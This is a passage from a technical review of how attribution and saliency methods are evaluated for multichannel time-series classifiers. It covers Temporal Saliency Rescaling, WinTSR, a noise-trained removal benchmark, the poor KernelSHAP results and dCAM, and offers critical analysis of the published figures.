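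The second comparison used handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. The image network received each digit as a picture, and the TCN received it as one channel of 784 time steps, two channels of 392, or 28 channels of 28. The maps were readable for the picture and the single channel, but not for the layouts with two or 28 channels.

Ismail and colleagues conclude that saliency maps fail when the time and channel axes are "conflated", but this describes the pattern without explaining it.

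### How much of this is measured

Most of the evidence is example pictures. Ismail and colleagues made only one measurement, for the middle box. They grouped the cells by whether their time step and their channel were informative, and plotted the gradients in each group. In the image network, cells that were informative on both counts had the highest values. In the TCN, gradients were higher at informative time steps, whatever the channel. This measurement covers one attribution method and one family of layouts. The size of the improvement is unknown because there are no precision or recall scores for the image network. For the digits there are only a few example maps, which can show that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful to the model.

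The first comparison also changes more than the filters. An image network and a TCN usually differ in their later layers too, so either difference could explain the clearer maps. The digit comparison is better controlled because three of its four versions use a TCN, but the length of the series still changes along with the number of channels, from 28 steps with 28 channels to 784 steps with one.

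Digits are also an easy case because they were originally images, and neighbouring pixels along either axis often belong to the same stroke. Channels rarely have such an order. Dixen, Heinrich and Burelli (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal*, point out that the electrodes of a brain recording have no meaningful arrangement along a single line. Channel order doesn't affect a TCN, because it has separate weights for every channel. An image network detects patterns among neighbouring rows, and the planted boxes suit it because they cover neighbouring channels, but shuffling the channels would scatter each box over the table.

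Ismail and colleagues warn against taking the result as advice to treat time series as images, because doing so in many cases lowers accuracy and increases the size of the input. A clear map of an image network also explains only that network, so a hospital that already uses a TCN learns nothing about its own model from the map.

### A possible cause: channels that share an error signal

The following explanation is a conjecture. It fits the published maps but does not come from Ismail and colleagues.

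A TCN's first layer adds up all the channels. At time step $s$, filter $k$ computes

$$z_k(s)=b_k+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\tau} w_{k,i,\tau}\,x_{i,s-\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the lag, the number of steps the filter looks back. Let $\delta_k(s)=\partial S_c/\partial z_k(s)$ be the error signal, which measures how much the class score would change if that filter's output rose slightly at step $s$. By the chain rule, the gradient of a cell is

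$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{i,t}}=\sum_k\sum_\tau w_{k,i,\tau}\,\delta_k(t+\tau)$$

The error signal has no channel index, so all channels at a given time step share it. It changes between recordings and can follow the evidence over time. The channels differ only in their weights $w$, which stay fixed after training.

For example, a single filter one step long might have weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6 for four channels. If the evidence is in channels 1 and 2 at step 30, the error signal is 2 at that step and close to zero elsewhere. The gradients at step 30 are then 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 and −1.2, so the map shows a bright stripe across all four channels. If the evidence in another recording is in channels 3 and 4 at step 10, the stripe moves to step 10, but channels 1 and 2 are still the brightest.

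Even when the box never moves, training can leave small nonzero weights on the uninformative channels. Weights start out random, and once a network classifies nearly every training case correctly, further training does little to remove what is left of them. A small leftover weight multiplied by a large error signal still gives a visible score.

In a two-dimensional convolution, a filter covers only a few neighbouring channels, at offsets $a$, and slides across the rest. Its outputs keep a channel position, and the gradient becomes

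$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{i,t}}=\sum_k\sum_a\sum_\tau v_{k,a,\tau}\,\delta_k(i+a,\,t+\tau)$$

Now the weights $v$ are the same for every channel, and the error signal has its own value at each channel position. If later layers don't use channel 3 at step 30, the error signal there is near zero and the cell stays dark. Leftover weights in those layers can still add speckle, but it would spread over the whole table rather than concentrate in the informative time steps.

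The results on the digits fit this account. With one channel, each pixel has its own time step and therefore its own error signal, while with two channels, the two pixels at each time step share one. If the channels are the upper and lower halves of the digit, strokes in one half should also appear faintly in the other half of the saliency map. Anyone with the trained networks could check this.

The same reasoning applies beyond plain gradients. Integrated Gradients averages gradients that all contain the same weights, and occlusion changes the output through those weights too. An LSTM also begins by taking weighted sums of all the channels at a time step. This could be why the stripes appeared with so many methods and networks. They are not inevitable, however, because some filters in a TCN with many filters can specialise in particular channels, and the error signals can then give one filter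 more weight than another.

### An experiment to test it

If the conjecture is right, the clarity of the maps depends on where the network first mixes the channels, not on the image format. Many networks for brain recordings filter each electrode separately along time and then take a weighted sum across electrodes. Dixen and colleagues note that these two steps are equivalent to one filter spanning all the electrodes when no activation function comes between them. The error signal at each electrode is then a shared signal multiplied by a fixed weight, so filtering the electrodes separately has no benefit. Separate filters could help only if a non-linear step came before the mixing.

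A test could use the 50-by-50 tables of the benchmark and three networks that differ only in their early layers:

1. The first network mixes all channels at once, like a TCN.
2. The second filters each channel separately, applies an activation function, and mixes the channels later.
3. The third slides two-dimensional filters over neighbouring channels.

The networks should have similar accuracy and similar numbers of weights, and the experimenter should confirm that each one relies on the box. The experimenter should then compare the networks' precision among the channels within informative time steps. If shared error signals cause the stripes, the second and third networks should both score higher than the first. If the benefit comes from using neighbouring channels, only the third should score higher, and shuffling the channels before training should remove its advantage.

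*XCM* (Fauvel, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used both kinds of filter in one network, some covering a single channel and others covering all channels, and applied Grad-CAM to each set. The single-channel filters gave a score for each channel at each time step. The filters covering all channels gave only one score per time step, which Fauvel and colleagues had to copy to every channel.

The XCM paper tested its network on a small dataset with a planted signal. Each recording had two channels of sine waves, with a square pulse in channel 1 from step 60 to step 80. In the example shown, the high-scoring stretch had an overlap of 0.65 with the pulse (their shared length divided by the total length they cover). An earlier network, MTEX-CNN, reached 0.41. But both networks also gave high scores at regular intervals to channel 2, which was the same in every recording. The test is weak evidence about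 mixing channels, because it used only ten training and ten test recordings and MTEX-CNN also starts with single-channel filters.

### Later studies of series turned into images

A series can also be turned into an image one channel at a time, instead of stacking the channels as rows. *CAFO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) turns each channel into a recurrence plot, which marks the pairs of time steps that have similar values. Its network filters each plot separately and learns a weight for every channel. On data from a smart shoe with 14 sensor channels, the three top-ranked channels gave 94 per cent accuracy after retraining, compared with 71 per cent for the three lowest-ranked and 95 per cent for all 14 in earlier work. This is good evidence that the ranking finds useful sensors but, as with ROAR, it does not show that the original model relied on them. The method scores whole channels,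 not individual cells. Kim and colleagues report that vision models seemed better at telling important channels from unimportant ones, but could not say whether the images or the models were responsible.

*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, November 2026) separates those two causes. Hutchinson and colleagues trained two identical image networks to detect a risk of dangerous heart rhythms from drawings of single heartbeats from one lead. One network received plain black traces, while the other received the same traces with colour filling the area under the QT interval, the part of the beat that doctors examine for this risk. They then scored eight attribution methods on 125 at-risk beats from 17 people with epilepsy.

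With colour, the maps from seven of the eight methods concentrated more on the QT region. Scores rose from 0.695 to 0.809 for plain gradients and from 0.692 to 0.801 for Integrated Gradients. Nearly all the maps also became more stable under small changes to the input. Since the two networks had the same architecture and the traces had the same shape and position, the difference must come from the colour. However, the colour lies in the same region that counts as correct, and this placement alone may account for part of the gain in localisation.

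In a removal test, the colour network's maps appeared far more faithful than the other network's. But the colour network was also much better at the task, flagging 85 of the 125 beats against 23 for the other. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the advantage disappeared, and for three methods it reversed. Any comparison between networks of different accuracy, such as an image network and a TCN, could be misleading in the same way.

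The style of drawing can also affect what a network learns. *VEIL* (Sooraj, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew 31 single-channel datasets as line, area, bar and scatter charts. On one dataset, features learned from one chart type gave 99 to 100 per cent accuracy on that type, but only 55 to 76 per cent on the others. A map laid over a chart may therefore highlight the edge of a bar or the density of dots rather than a pattern in the signal. Sooraj and colleagues inspected Grad-CAM maps but had no ground truth to score them against. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) also shows attention maps for a few examples without scoring them.

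None of these studies scores cell-level maps for the same multichannel data treated both as an image and as a raw series, so the 2020 comparison remains suggestive but unconfirmed.

### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Switching to images requires a new network. Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, works on the existing one. It builds on their observation that ordinary maps usually find the right time steps, and it scores time and channels separately. Given any attribution method $R$, it goes as follows:

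1. Compute the ordinary map $R(X)$.
2. For each time step $t$, set all channels at that step to zero and compute the map again. The time score $\Delta_t$ is the sum of the absolute changes over the whole map.
3. Keep the time steps whose score exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, and give every cell in the others a score of zero.
4. In each remaining time step, set one cell at a time to zero, compute the map again and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the channel score $\Delta_{i,t}$.
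5. Multiply the two scores: $R^{\mathrm{TSR}}_{i,t}=\Delta_{i,t}\times\Delta_t$.

Step 4 of the printed algorithm is ambiguous because its comment describes masking a channel at one time step, but its formula masks the channel at every time step. The published amount of computation is consistent only with masking one time step.

TSR measures how much masking changes the saliency map rather than the model's output, so what it measures depends on the underlying saliency method. If the class score is a linear function of the cells, its gradient is the same for every input. Masking then never changes the gradient map, and TSR with plain gradients scores every cell zero. With Integrated Gradients and a zero reference, masking a cell in the same model changes the map by exactly the size of that cell's contribution.

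For the TCN, TSR improved plain gradients on every score:

| Data and method | AUPR | AUP | AUR | Mean accuracy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle box, plain gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.9 |
| Middle box, gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.2 |
| Moving box, plain gradient | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.4 |
| Moving box, gradient with TSR | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.0 |

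On the middle box, the improvement that Ismail and colleagues call substantial is small compared with what was possible. A random map there gets an AUP of about 0.32 to 0.34, and a perfect one gets 0.90 to 0.95, depending on where the curve starts. TSR's 0.381 is at most roughly a tenth of the way from random to perfect.

Some of the gain may come from the size of the cell values rather than from the model. Masking with zero changes a cell more if its value is far from zero, and the planted shift moves values away from zero. If the background is independent noise and the box is 30 by 30 cells, a map that scores each cell by its distance from zero, without using a model, has a weighted precision of 0.45 over the whole table and more at the top of the ranking. That would beat TSR's result. The comparison is rough because the published figures may include backgrounds where the shift stands out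 less, but such a map would be a useful control alongside the random one.

TSR failed with SmoothGrad. Ismail and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's random noise makes it a poor basis for comparison, and their supplement lists GradientSHAP, which also draws random samples, as a second exception. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If each score has a sampling error with standard deviation $s$, two maps of the same unaltered input differ by about $1.13s$ per cell on average. Over 2,500 cells, the total is about $2{,}800s$. Every cell receives this amount whether it matters or not, which easily hides the effect of masking a single cell.

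An independent test was less favourable to TSR. Höllig and colleagues applied it to plain gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion on their version of the benchmark data. With TSR, the maps were slightly simpler, but slightly fewer of their top-ranked cells fell in the planted region. Results for the share of saliency in that region were mixed. Two of the four methods are those that Ismail and colleagues list as exceptions, so the averages probably understate how well TSR works with a suitable method.

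*EXCODER* (2026) raises a different objection, that scoring single time points may hide patterns that extend over several steps.

### The cost, and two cheaper versions

TSR has to compute many maps. With $T$ time steps and $N$ channels, Ismail and colleagues put the number at about $T+T(1-\alpha)N$, where $\alpha$ now stands for the share of time steps that the threshold excludes. They also offer two shortcuts. One masks channels in groups of $G$. The other, called TFSR, masks each whole time step once and each whole channel once, then multiplies the two scores. For a table of 50 by 50 cells, the numbers are:

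| Version | Maps to compute | If no steps are excluded | If 90% of steps are excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSR | $T+T(1-\alpha)N$ | 2,550 | 300 |
| TSR with channels in groups of 10 | $T+T(1-\alpha)N/G$ | 300 | 75 |
| TFSR | $T+N$ | 100 | 100 |

These figures count maps, not model runs. If Integrated Gradients uses 50 points along its path, full TSR needs 127,500 gradient calculations to explain one recording.

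TFSR takes little compute, but it cannot represent some patterns. Suppose channel 1 matters only at step 10 and channel 2 only at step 40. Both channels and both steps get high scores, so multiplying the scores also highlights channel 1 at step 40 and channel 2 at step 10. The planted boxes do not reveal this fault because each is a single rectangle, which such a product can reproduce.

### WinTSR

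*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) removed most of the computation by measuring changes in the model's output directly, without an underlying attribution method. It replaces all the channels at one time step with random values and records how much the prediction changes. It then does the same for each cell and multiplies the cell's effect by the normalised effect of its time step. This amounts to occlusion weighted by the effect of each time step. In the paper's experiments, WinTSR ran 32 to 367 times faster than TSR with Integrated Gradients. On one Transformer, it took 6.3 minutes on average, compared with 1,002 for TSR.

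Islam and Fox compared 11 methods on five forecasting and classification models, using electricity consumption, road traffic and hospital records. They masked the 5 to 15 per cent of cells that each method ranked highest, which should change the prediction a lot, and then masked everything else, which should change it little. WinTSR had the best average rank on all three datasets, with 1.4, 1.4 and 2.4. Feature ablation, which is essentially the same procedure without the time weighting, came second each time, with 2.6, 2.8 and 3.6. The weighting therefore seems to help, but much of WinTSR's performance comes from simple occlusion. The test also suits both methods, because they calculate their scores in the same way, by masking cells and recording the change in output.

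TSR had a strange result on the hospital records, where the task was to predict which patients would die. On the four models where it ran, masking its top cells had by far the largest effect of any method, but keeping only those cells preserved the prediction worst. Islam and Fox label the figures as drops in AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. But one of TSR's drops is 0.90, for a model whose AUC started at 0.77, so the figures must be on some other scale and their size means little.

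None of this shows whether WinTSR solves the problem that led to TSR. Four of the five channels in the electricity and traffic data only encode the date and time, and nobody knows which of the 32 channels in the hospital data a correct map would mark. Islam and Fox did not run WinTSR on the planted boxes, where a stripe across the wrong channels would be visible.

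## A benchmark that trains the model on corrupted signals

ROAR avoids distribution shift by training a new network, but the saliency maps explain the original one. Turbé and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) instead corrupted the training recordings from the start, so that the network learned to classify signals with gaps. They then explained and tested that same network.

### Noise during training

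For each batch of training recordings, Turbé and colleagues drew a share of the signal to corrupt, between 0 and 80 per cent, and a block length, between 1 and 7 time steps. They set both limits by looking at saliency maps, which rarely gave positive scores to more than 80 per cent of a recording. They replaced the chosen share, in blocks of the chosen length, with random noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which matches the scale of the normalised signals. The removal test later fills cells with the same noise.

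They conclude, somewhat too strongly, that a fall in the network's output can no longer come from distribution shift and must reflect lost information. Random blocks leave at least a fifth of the recording intact, so they almost never wipe out all the evidence while sparing everything else. Removal guided by a perfect map does that, so the network sees familiar noise in an unfamiliar arrangement. Somewhat reassuringly, an earlier version of the work, *InterpretTime* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022), repeated the removal test with shuffled time steps instead of noise, and the methods ranked in a similar order.

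The training scheme also has a drawback, because the network it produces may differ from an ordinary one. Suppose a network could recognise a heart condition from one sharp notch in the trace. If noise often hides the notch during training, the network may learn to use other signs too, and a faithful map will show them. An ordinary network might use the notch alone. A hospital that already has a trained network cannot apply the scheme to it. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) raise this objection in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*.

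### Data in which the class depends on frequency

Turbé and colleagues had criticised the 2020 benchmark because a network could solve it from averages. Their own artificial recordings have six channels of 500 time steps, which represent one second. They are built as follows:

1. Every channel carries a slow sine wave with a frequency between 2 and 5 hertz.
2. Two channels, chosen at random for each recording, also get a faster wave that lasts 100 steps and starts at a random time. Its frequency is a whole number from 10 to 50.
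3. Each of the other four channels has a 50 per cent chance of getting a square wave, which is a distraction.
4. The class is 1 if the two fast frequencies add up to at least 60, and 0 otherwise.

The network has to measure how quickly the signal oscillates in each of two channels. A model that could use only one of the two fast waves would be right at most about 75 per cent of the time. The three networks in the study reached 93 to 96 per cent on test recordings, so they must have used both. A planted-signal test needs this kind of separate evidence, but the accuracy does not show that the networks used all 200 planted cells. A 50-hertz wave completes ten cycles in 100 steps, and a network may need only a few of them.

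Serramazza and colleagues confirmed that order in time matters in this benchmark. On a version with eight channels, the better of two linear models reached 52 per cent accuracy, close to chance, whereas a linear model had classified their recreation of the 2020 data perfectly.

The study also used two real datasets. FordA contains readings from a part of a car, some of which show a fault. It has only one channel, so it cannot test whether a method finds the right channel. The other dataset has 6,877 twelve-lead ECG recordings, 1,857 of them with right bundle branch block. Turbé and colleagues cut each recording into beats, aligned the beats on their highest peak, and averaged them into one 0.9-second beat per lead.

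Lining up the beats makes the task easier, because a given part of the heartbeat always falls at about the same time step. Serramazza and colleagues found that a linear model reached 94.9 per cent accuracy on these recordings, compared with 93.1 to 96.7 per cent for four leading classifiers. They consider the dataset too easy for judging explanations of time series. It can still show whether a method finds the right lead, but it is a poor test of how well the method finds patterns that occur at unpredictable times.

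### From a falling probability to a score

Let $S(X)$ be the probability that the network gives to the class being explained, and $\bar{X}$ the recording after some cells have been replaced with noise. The normalised drop is

$$\tilde{S}(\bar{X})=\frac{S(X)-S(\bar{X})}{S(X)}$$

A drop of 0 means that the replacement did not change the probability, and a drop of 1 means that the probability fell to zero. The experimenter replaces only cells with positive scores, first the top 5 per cent of them, then the top 15 per cent, and so on up to 95 and finally 100 per cent. The drop is then plotted against the share of all cells that were replaced. The main score is the area under this curve, here called $A_{\text{top}}$.

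Methods differ in how many cells they score positively, so the curves end at different points. Turbé and colleagues extend each one as a flat line from its last point to the right-hand edge. A made-up example with fewer steps shows the effect. The map scores 40 per cent of the cells positively:

| Positive cells replaced | Share of all cells | Probability of the class | Normalised drop |
|---|---|---|---|
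| none | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| top 25% | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| top 50% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| all | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The area up to the last point is 0.225. The flat extension from 0.40 to 1, at a height of 0.80, adds 0.48, for a total of 0.705. About two thirds of the score therefore depends only on which cells are positive, not on their order. If replacing the lowest-scored positive cells first gives drops of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, a map that ranks the same cells in reverse order would still score 0.59.

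A second score is meant to capture the order better. It combines $A_{\text{top}}$ with $A_{\text{bottom}}$, the area under the curve when the lowest positive scores go first, which should be small:

$$F1=\frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1-A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}}+(1-A_{\text{bottom}})}$$

Turbé and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, but it lacks the factor of 2, so a perfect method gets 0.5 instead of 1. The published F1 scores also cannot come directly from the published areas. For one network, KernelSHAP has an area of 0.025 and an F1 of −0.006, but the formula cannot produce a negative score from a positive area. The most likely explanation is that F1 uses the curve without its flat extension, which gives 0.18 in the example. This would also explain why no F1 score in the study exceeds 0.303, since a curve that stops halfway across the plot has an area of at most 0.5.

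Neither score checks the negative part of a map, the cells that a method marks as evidence against the class. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which uses an extended version of the benchmark, describes this as the benchmark's most notable difference from another removal test, which ranks cells by the absolute value of their scores.

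### Shapley value sampling usually leads

Turbé and colleagues tested six attribution methods on a convolutional network, a Transformer and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the recording both forwards and backwards. These are the areas under the top curve, where higher is better:

| Network | Data | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP | Shapley value sampling | Random control |
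|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Synthetic | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.291 | 0.554 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | FordA | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.283 | 0.364 | 0.207 | 0.380 | 0.181 |
| LSTM | Heart | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.262 | 0.326 | 0.099 | 0.348 | 0.088 |
| Convolutional | Synthetic | 0.626 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.659 | 0.335 | 0.757 | 0.312 |
| Convolutional | FordA | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.419 | 0.485 | 0.247 | 0.499 | 0.214 |
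| Convolutional | Heart | 0.280 | 0.465 | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.025 | 0.341 | 0.047 |
| Transformer | Synthetic | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.362 | 0.943 | 0.407 |
| Transformer | FordA | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.382 | 0.438 | 0.272 | 0.650 | 0.248 |
| Transformer | Heart | 0.441 | 0.539 | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.150 | 0.619 | 0.156 |

Shapley value sampling comes first in eight of the nine rows, once in a tie with GradientSHAP. The exception is the convolutional network on heart recordings, where DeepSHAP leads clearly and Shapley value sampling is third. On FordA, Shapley value sampling has a large lead for the Transformer but a lead of only 0.012 for the convolutional network, and with one figure per combination, a gap that small is weak evidence of a real difference. DeepSHAP has the best F1 score for the convolutional network on all three datasets.

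Every method except KernelSHAP beats the random control in every row, usually by a wide margin. These results are much better than those from 2020, but they do not show that the earlier verdict was wrong, because the two studies used different data, networks and scores. FordA is also a weak test for two of the networks, because the LSTM classified only 77 per cent of the test cases correctly and the Transformer 85 per cent.

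The test probably favours Shapley value sampling, because both replace cells and run the network again. A network trained with gaps may also give more sensible outputs on the half-filled tables that the method needs. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP used 50 random test recordings as references, while the other four methods used the average recording, which may account for some of the differences between methods.

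Plain gradients are missing from the table, but *InterpretTime* included them in a test on artificial data from chaotic systems. They came fifth of six for the convolutional network and the Transformer, and third for the LSTM. *InterpretTime* also compared the maps with the information planted in this data, by checking whether they avoided stretches of pure noise. GradientSHAP or plain gradients matched the planted information best in every case, though Shapley value sampling and Integrated Gradients did best in the removal test. Different methods can therefore do best in the two kinds of test, even with the same networks and data.

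### Why KernelSHAP did so badly

KernelSHAP scores below the random control in four of the nine rows and barely above it in the others. But it estimates the same quantity as Shapley value sampling, which usually scores best, so the two should give nearly the same map with enough computation and the same reference.

The likely reason is that KernelSHAP ran the network too few times. It replaces random groups of cells, records the output each time, and fits a linear regression with one coefficient per cell. Turbé and colleagues used Captum, Meta's open-source library. They do not give their setting, but the documentation for Captum's *KernelShap* lists a default of 25 runs and treats every number in the input as a separate feature. A synthetic recording has 3,000 cells, so the regression would have 25 equations for 3,000 unknowns, and nearly all of the countless maps that fit them equally well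 would be wrong.

Other software uses more runs by default. The version of KernelSHAP in RAPIDS, a collection of data-science libraries, makes 2,048 runs plus two per cell, or 8,048 for the same recording. The SHAP library's version has the same default. Captum's documentation recommends combining the inputs into a small number of groups.

Results from Serramazza and colleagues, who also used Captum, support this explanation. On their eight-channel version of the synthetic data, KernelSHAP took four minutes to explain a Transformer, while Shapley value sampling took 6.3 hours. KernelSHAP's maps matched the planted cells no better than random scores on any of four classifiers, with an average precision of about 0.05. They then divided each channel into 5 to 20 segments and gave every cell in a segment the same score, which left at most 160 scores to estimate. KernelSHAP's average precision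 rose to between 0.13 and 0.23. Some of that gain would come with any sensible method, because the planted waves are long segments, but random scores stayed at 0.05.

This explains scores close to the random control, but not scores below it. Those may result from how the curves end. If the random control gives every cell a positive score, its curve continues until the whole recording is noise. KernelSHAP would give many cells negative scores, so its curve would stop earlier, usually at a smaller drop, and the flat extension would keep it at that drop up to the edge.

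### Scores that rank but do not add up

Turbé and colleagues tested whether attribution scores can be read as shares of the prediction. On this reading, if the network gives a class a probability of 1 and a cell scores 0.1, the cell accounts for 10 per cent of the result.

Their argument starts from methods whose scores add up to the output. Let $R^+$ be the sum of the positive scores, $R^-$ the sum of the negative ones, and $\phi_0$ a constant, so that $S(X)=R^++R^-+\phi_0$. If replacing a cell simply subtracts its score, then replacing all the positive cells lowers the output by $R^+$, and replacing the top $k$ per cent lowers it by the sum of their scores, $R_k^+$. The fall as a share of the largest fall should therefore equal the share of positive score removed:

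$$\frac{S(X)-S(\bar{X}_k)}{S(X)-S(\bar{X}_{100})}=\frac{R_k^+}{R^+}$$

A well-calibrated method would follow the diagonal on a plot of one side against the other. None of the six methods did this on any network or dataset, and the shape of the error differed between networks. Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores work as a ranking. A cell with a score of 0.1 matters more than one with 0.05, but does not necessarily account for a tenth of the prediction.

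The warning is useful, but it does not show that the methods computed their scores incorrectly. Replacing a cell "simply subtracts its score" only if cells contribute independently. In the earlier example of a product of two cells, replacing one with zero removes half of the total Shapley score but all of the output. Even a perfectly computed map therefore misses the diagonal when cells interact, as they must in a task that depends on the sum of two frequencies. Replacing cells with noise instead of the method's own reference value can also move the curve off the diagonal.

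### The same test without the special training

Serramazza and colleagues ran the benchmark on networks trained in the ordinary way and could not reproduce the original results. With noise as the replacement, the methods all scored nearly the same, and their ranking was only weakly related to how well their maps matched the planted cells. As the noise increased, all four classifiers came to assign every recording to class 0, so a recording that belongs to class 0 could not be misclassified, regardless of the map's quality.

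This experiment left out the step that Turbé and colleagues consider essential, so it was not a replication. If anything, it supports their point that a network not trained on noise reacts to the noise itself. It also shows that the benchmark in its original form cannot judge explanations of ordinary networks. Serramazza and colleagues got clearer differences by replacing cells with zeros or averages. Feature ablation, which the original study had not included, then had the highest area on all four classifiers, ahead of Shapley value sampling.

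Shapley value sampling did worse in their comparison with the planted cells than in the original table. It was the best method on one of the four classifiers when each cell had its own score, but seventh of nine on the Transformer, with an average precision of 0.194 against 0.370 for feature ablation. Low average precision can also mean that a network used only part of each wave.

### One patient at a time

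The heart recording with four conflicting maps, described at the start, comes from this study. The network was the Transformer, and the methods were Shapley value sampling, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP. On the heart data, Shapley value sampling, which produced the compact map, has an area of 0.619, and KernelSHAP, which produced the scattered one, has an area of 0.150. This difference is a reason to trust the compact map that doesn't depend on whether it looks right to a cardiologist.

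The reliance on a single lead also shows a limit of the training scheme. A block of seven steps lasts 14 milliseconds in these recordings. Such short gaps seldom hide a whole lead, so training did little to make the network learn the signs in the others.

The benchmark score is an average over many patients, however, and a doctor needs to know whether the map is right for one of them. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), two of whom were on the original team, addressed this in a follow-up study, *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*. They replaced the 15 per cent of positive cells that DeepSHAP ranked highest in each synthetic recording. The average drop looked good at 0.66, but of the four recordings they show, two had large drops and two had almost none. The top-ranked cells clustered on the fast waves in the recordings with large drops and were scattered over the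 whole recording in the other two.

Wei and colleagues therefore look at the distribution of drops across recordings. A reliable method should produce large drops in nearly every recording, with a few failures forming a thin tail on the low side. They measure this with skewness, which is negative when the long tail is on the low side, and kurtosis, which is high when most values bunch tightly together. They calculate both at every removal level and combine the levels into one score for each statistic.

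The same six methods were tested on a four-channel version of the synthetic data and on 20 public datasets, 14 of which have only one channel. DeepSHAP was the best and most consistent method for convolutional networks, and Shapley value sampling was for LSTMs and Transformers. KernelSHAP had the worst average performance on all 20 public datasets with all three networks. For LSTMs and Transformers, the other four methods, including Integrated Gradients, did well on some datasets and poorly on others. Methods with better average performance were usually also more consistent.

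Kurtosis can be misleading on its own. In a test with added noise, KernelSHAP had the highest kurtosis score on the convolutional network and the LSTM because it failed consistently, with its drops clustered near zero. Wei and colleagues also rescale each measure so that the worst of the six methods gets 0 and the best gets 1, which shows their order but not how far any of them is above chance.

A small drop for one patient does not prove that the map is wrong either, because the network may be so confident that losing the right cells has little effect. Wei and colleagues tested this by training a Transformer to give probabilities near 0.5 when the two frequencies added up to almost 60, and more extreme probabilities when the sum was further from 60. For a sum of 40, the target probability of class 0 was 0.75. The drops became larger and more uniform across recordings, while the order of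 the methods stayed the same. The comparison between methods thus seems fairly robust to this effect, but the drop for an individual patient depends on the network's confidence as well as on the map.

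## SHAP against a purpose-built method on human movement data

The six methods that Turbé and colleagues compared are general-purpose tools that also work on images. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) introduced a class activation method designed for multichannel signals. In 2023, Serramazza and colleagues compared it with SHAP on recordings of people jumping and lifting a barbell, and SHAP did better where the class depended on several channels. But the two methods explained different models, and the study scored their explanations with a third set of models. A second study in 2024 tested both methods on the same network.

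### How dCAM scores each channel

dCAM builds on the class activation map, or CAM, which works on convolutional networks that average their last feature maps over time before classifying. If $A_m(t)$ is the output of filter $m$ in the last convolutional layer at step $t$, and $w_m^c$ is the weight that links this filter to class $c$, then

$$\mathrm{CAM}_c(t)=\sum_m w_m^c\,A_m(t)$$

This gives one score per time step and none per channel, because the first layer has already mixed the channels. dCAM recovers the channels by changing their order and watching how the activation responds:

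1. Arrange the $N$ channels in a block of $N$ rows. Each row holds all the channels, shifted by one place from the row before. Three channels give the rows ABC, BCA and CAB, so every channel occupies every place once.
2. Train an image-style network on these blocks. Its first filters cover a whole row at a time, with separate weights for each place in the row.
3. Compute a CAM for every row.
4. Shuffle the channels, build a new block and repeat. Boniol and colleagues used 100 random orders.
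5. For channel $i$, place $p$ and step $t$, average the activations of all rows in which channel $i$ stood at place $p$. Call the result $M_{i,p}(t)$.
6. Multiply the variance over places by the overall mean at that step:

$$R_{i,t}=\operatorname{Var}_p\big[M_{i,p}(t)\big]\times\operatorname{Mean}_{j,p}\big[M_{j,p}(t)\big]$$

The mean and variance identify the important time steps and channels, respectively. Moving an unimportant channel to another place should change little, so its variance is low. An average over places could not distinguish the channels, because every channel appears once in every row and they all have the same average.

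The same arithmetic makes it harder for dCAM to tell channels apart when there are few of them. With two channels, A and B, putting A first always puts B second, so both have the same variance and dCAM gives them identical scores. With three channels, if one matters and the other two are interchangeable, each of those two still gets a quarter of its score. With eight channels, the share falls to about 2 per cent.

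Boniol and colleagues compared dCAM with a simpler design that filters each channel separately, using data with planted patterns and at least ten channels. In the first task, only one class contained the patterns, so a network could classify the data one channel at a time. In the second, both classes contained patterns, but two of them occurred at the same moment in only one class. On ten-channel data made from measurements of star brightness, the simpler design had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.92 on the first task, against 0.38 for dCAM. On the second task it scored 0.025, close to the 0.021 of random scores, while dCAM scored 0.43. The simpler network could not classify the data in the second task because it does not compare channels. dCAM should therefore be most useful where channels have to be combined, at least when there are not too many. With 60 channels, the dCAM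 network barely beat chance on the second task, and its maps were no better than random.

Another weakness is that the method does not retrain the network on the shuffled orders, which differ greatly from its training data. Boniol and colleagues suggest counting how many orders the network still classifies correctly. If the count is low, the map is probably poor, but a high count does not guarantee a good one.

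### Cutting the series into segments for SHAP

One jump recording has 1,788 cells, too many for SHAP to score quickly one by one. *timeXplain* (2020), a software library for explaining time-series classifiers, scores whole segments instead.

The library accepts only single-channel series, so Serramazza and colleagues adapted the data in two ways. In the first, they joined the channels end to end, trained one ROCKET classifier on the combined series, explained it with ten segments per channel, and reshaped the scores back into a table. In the second, they trained and explained a separate ROCKET model for each channel and stacked the results.

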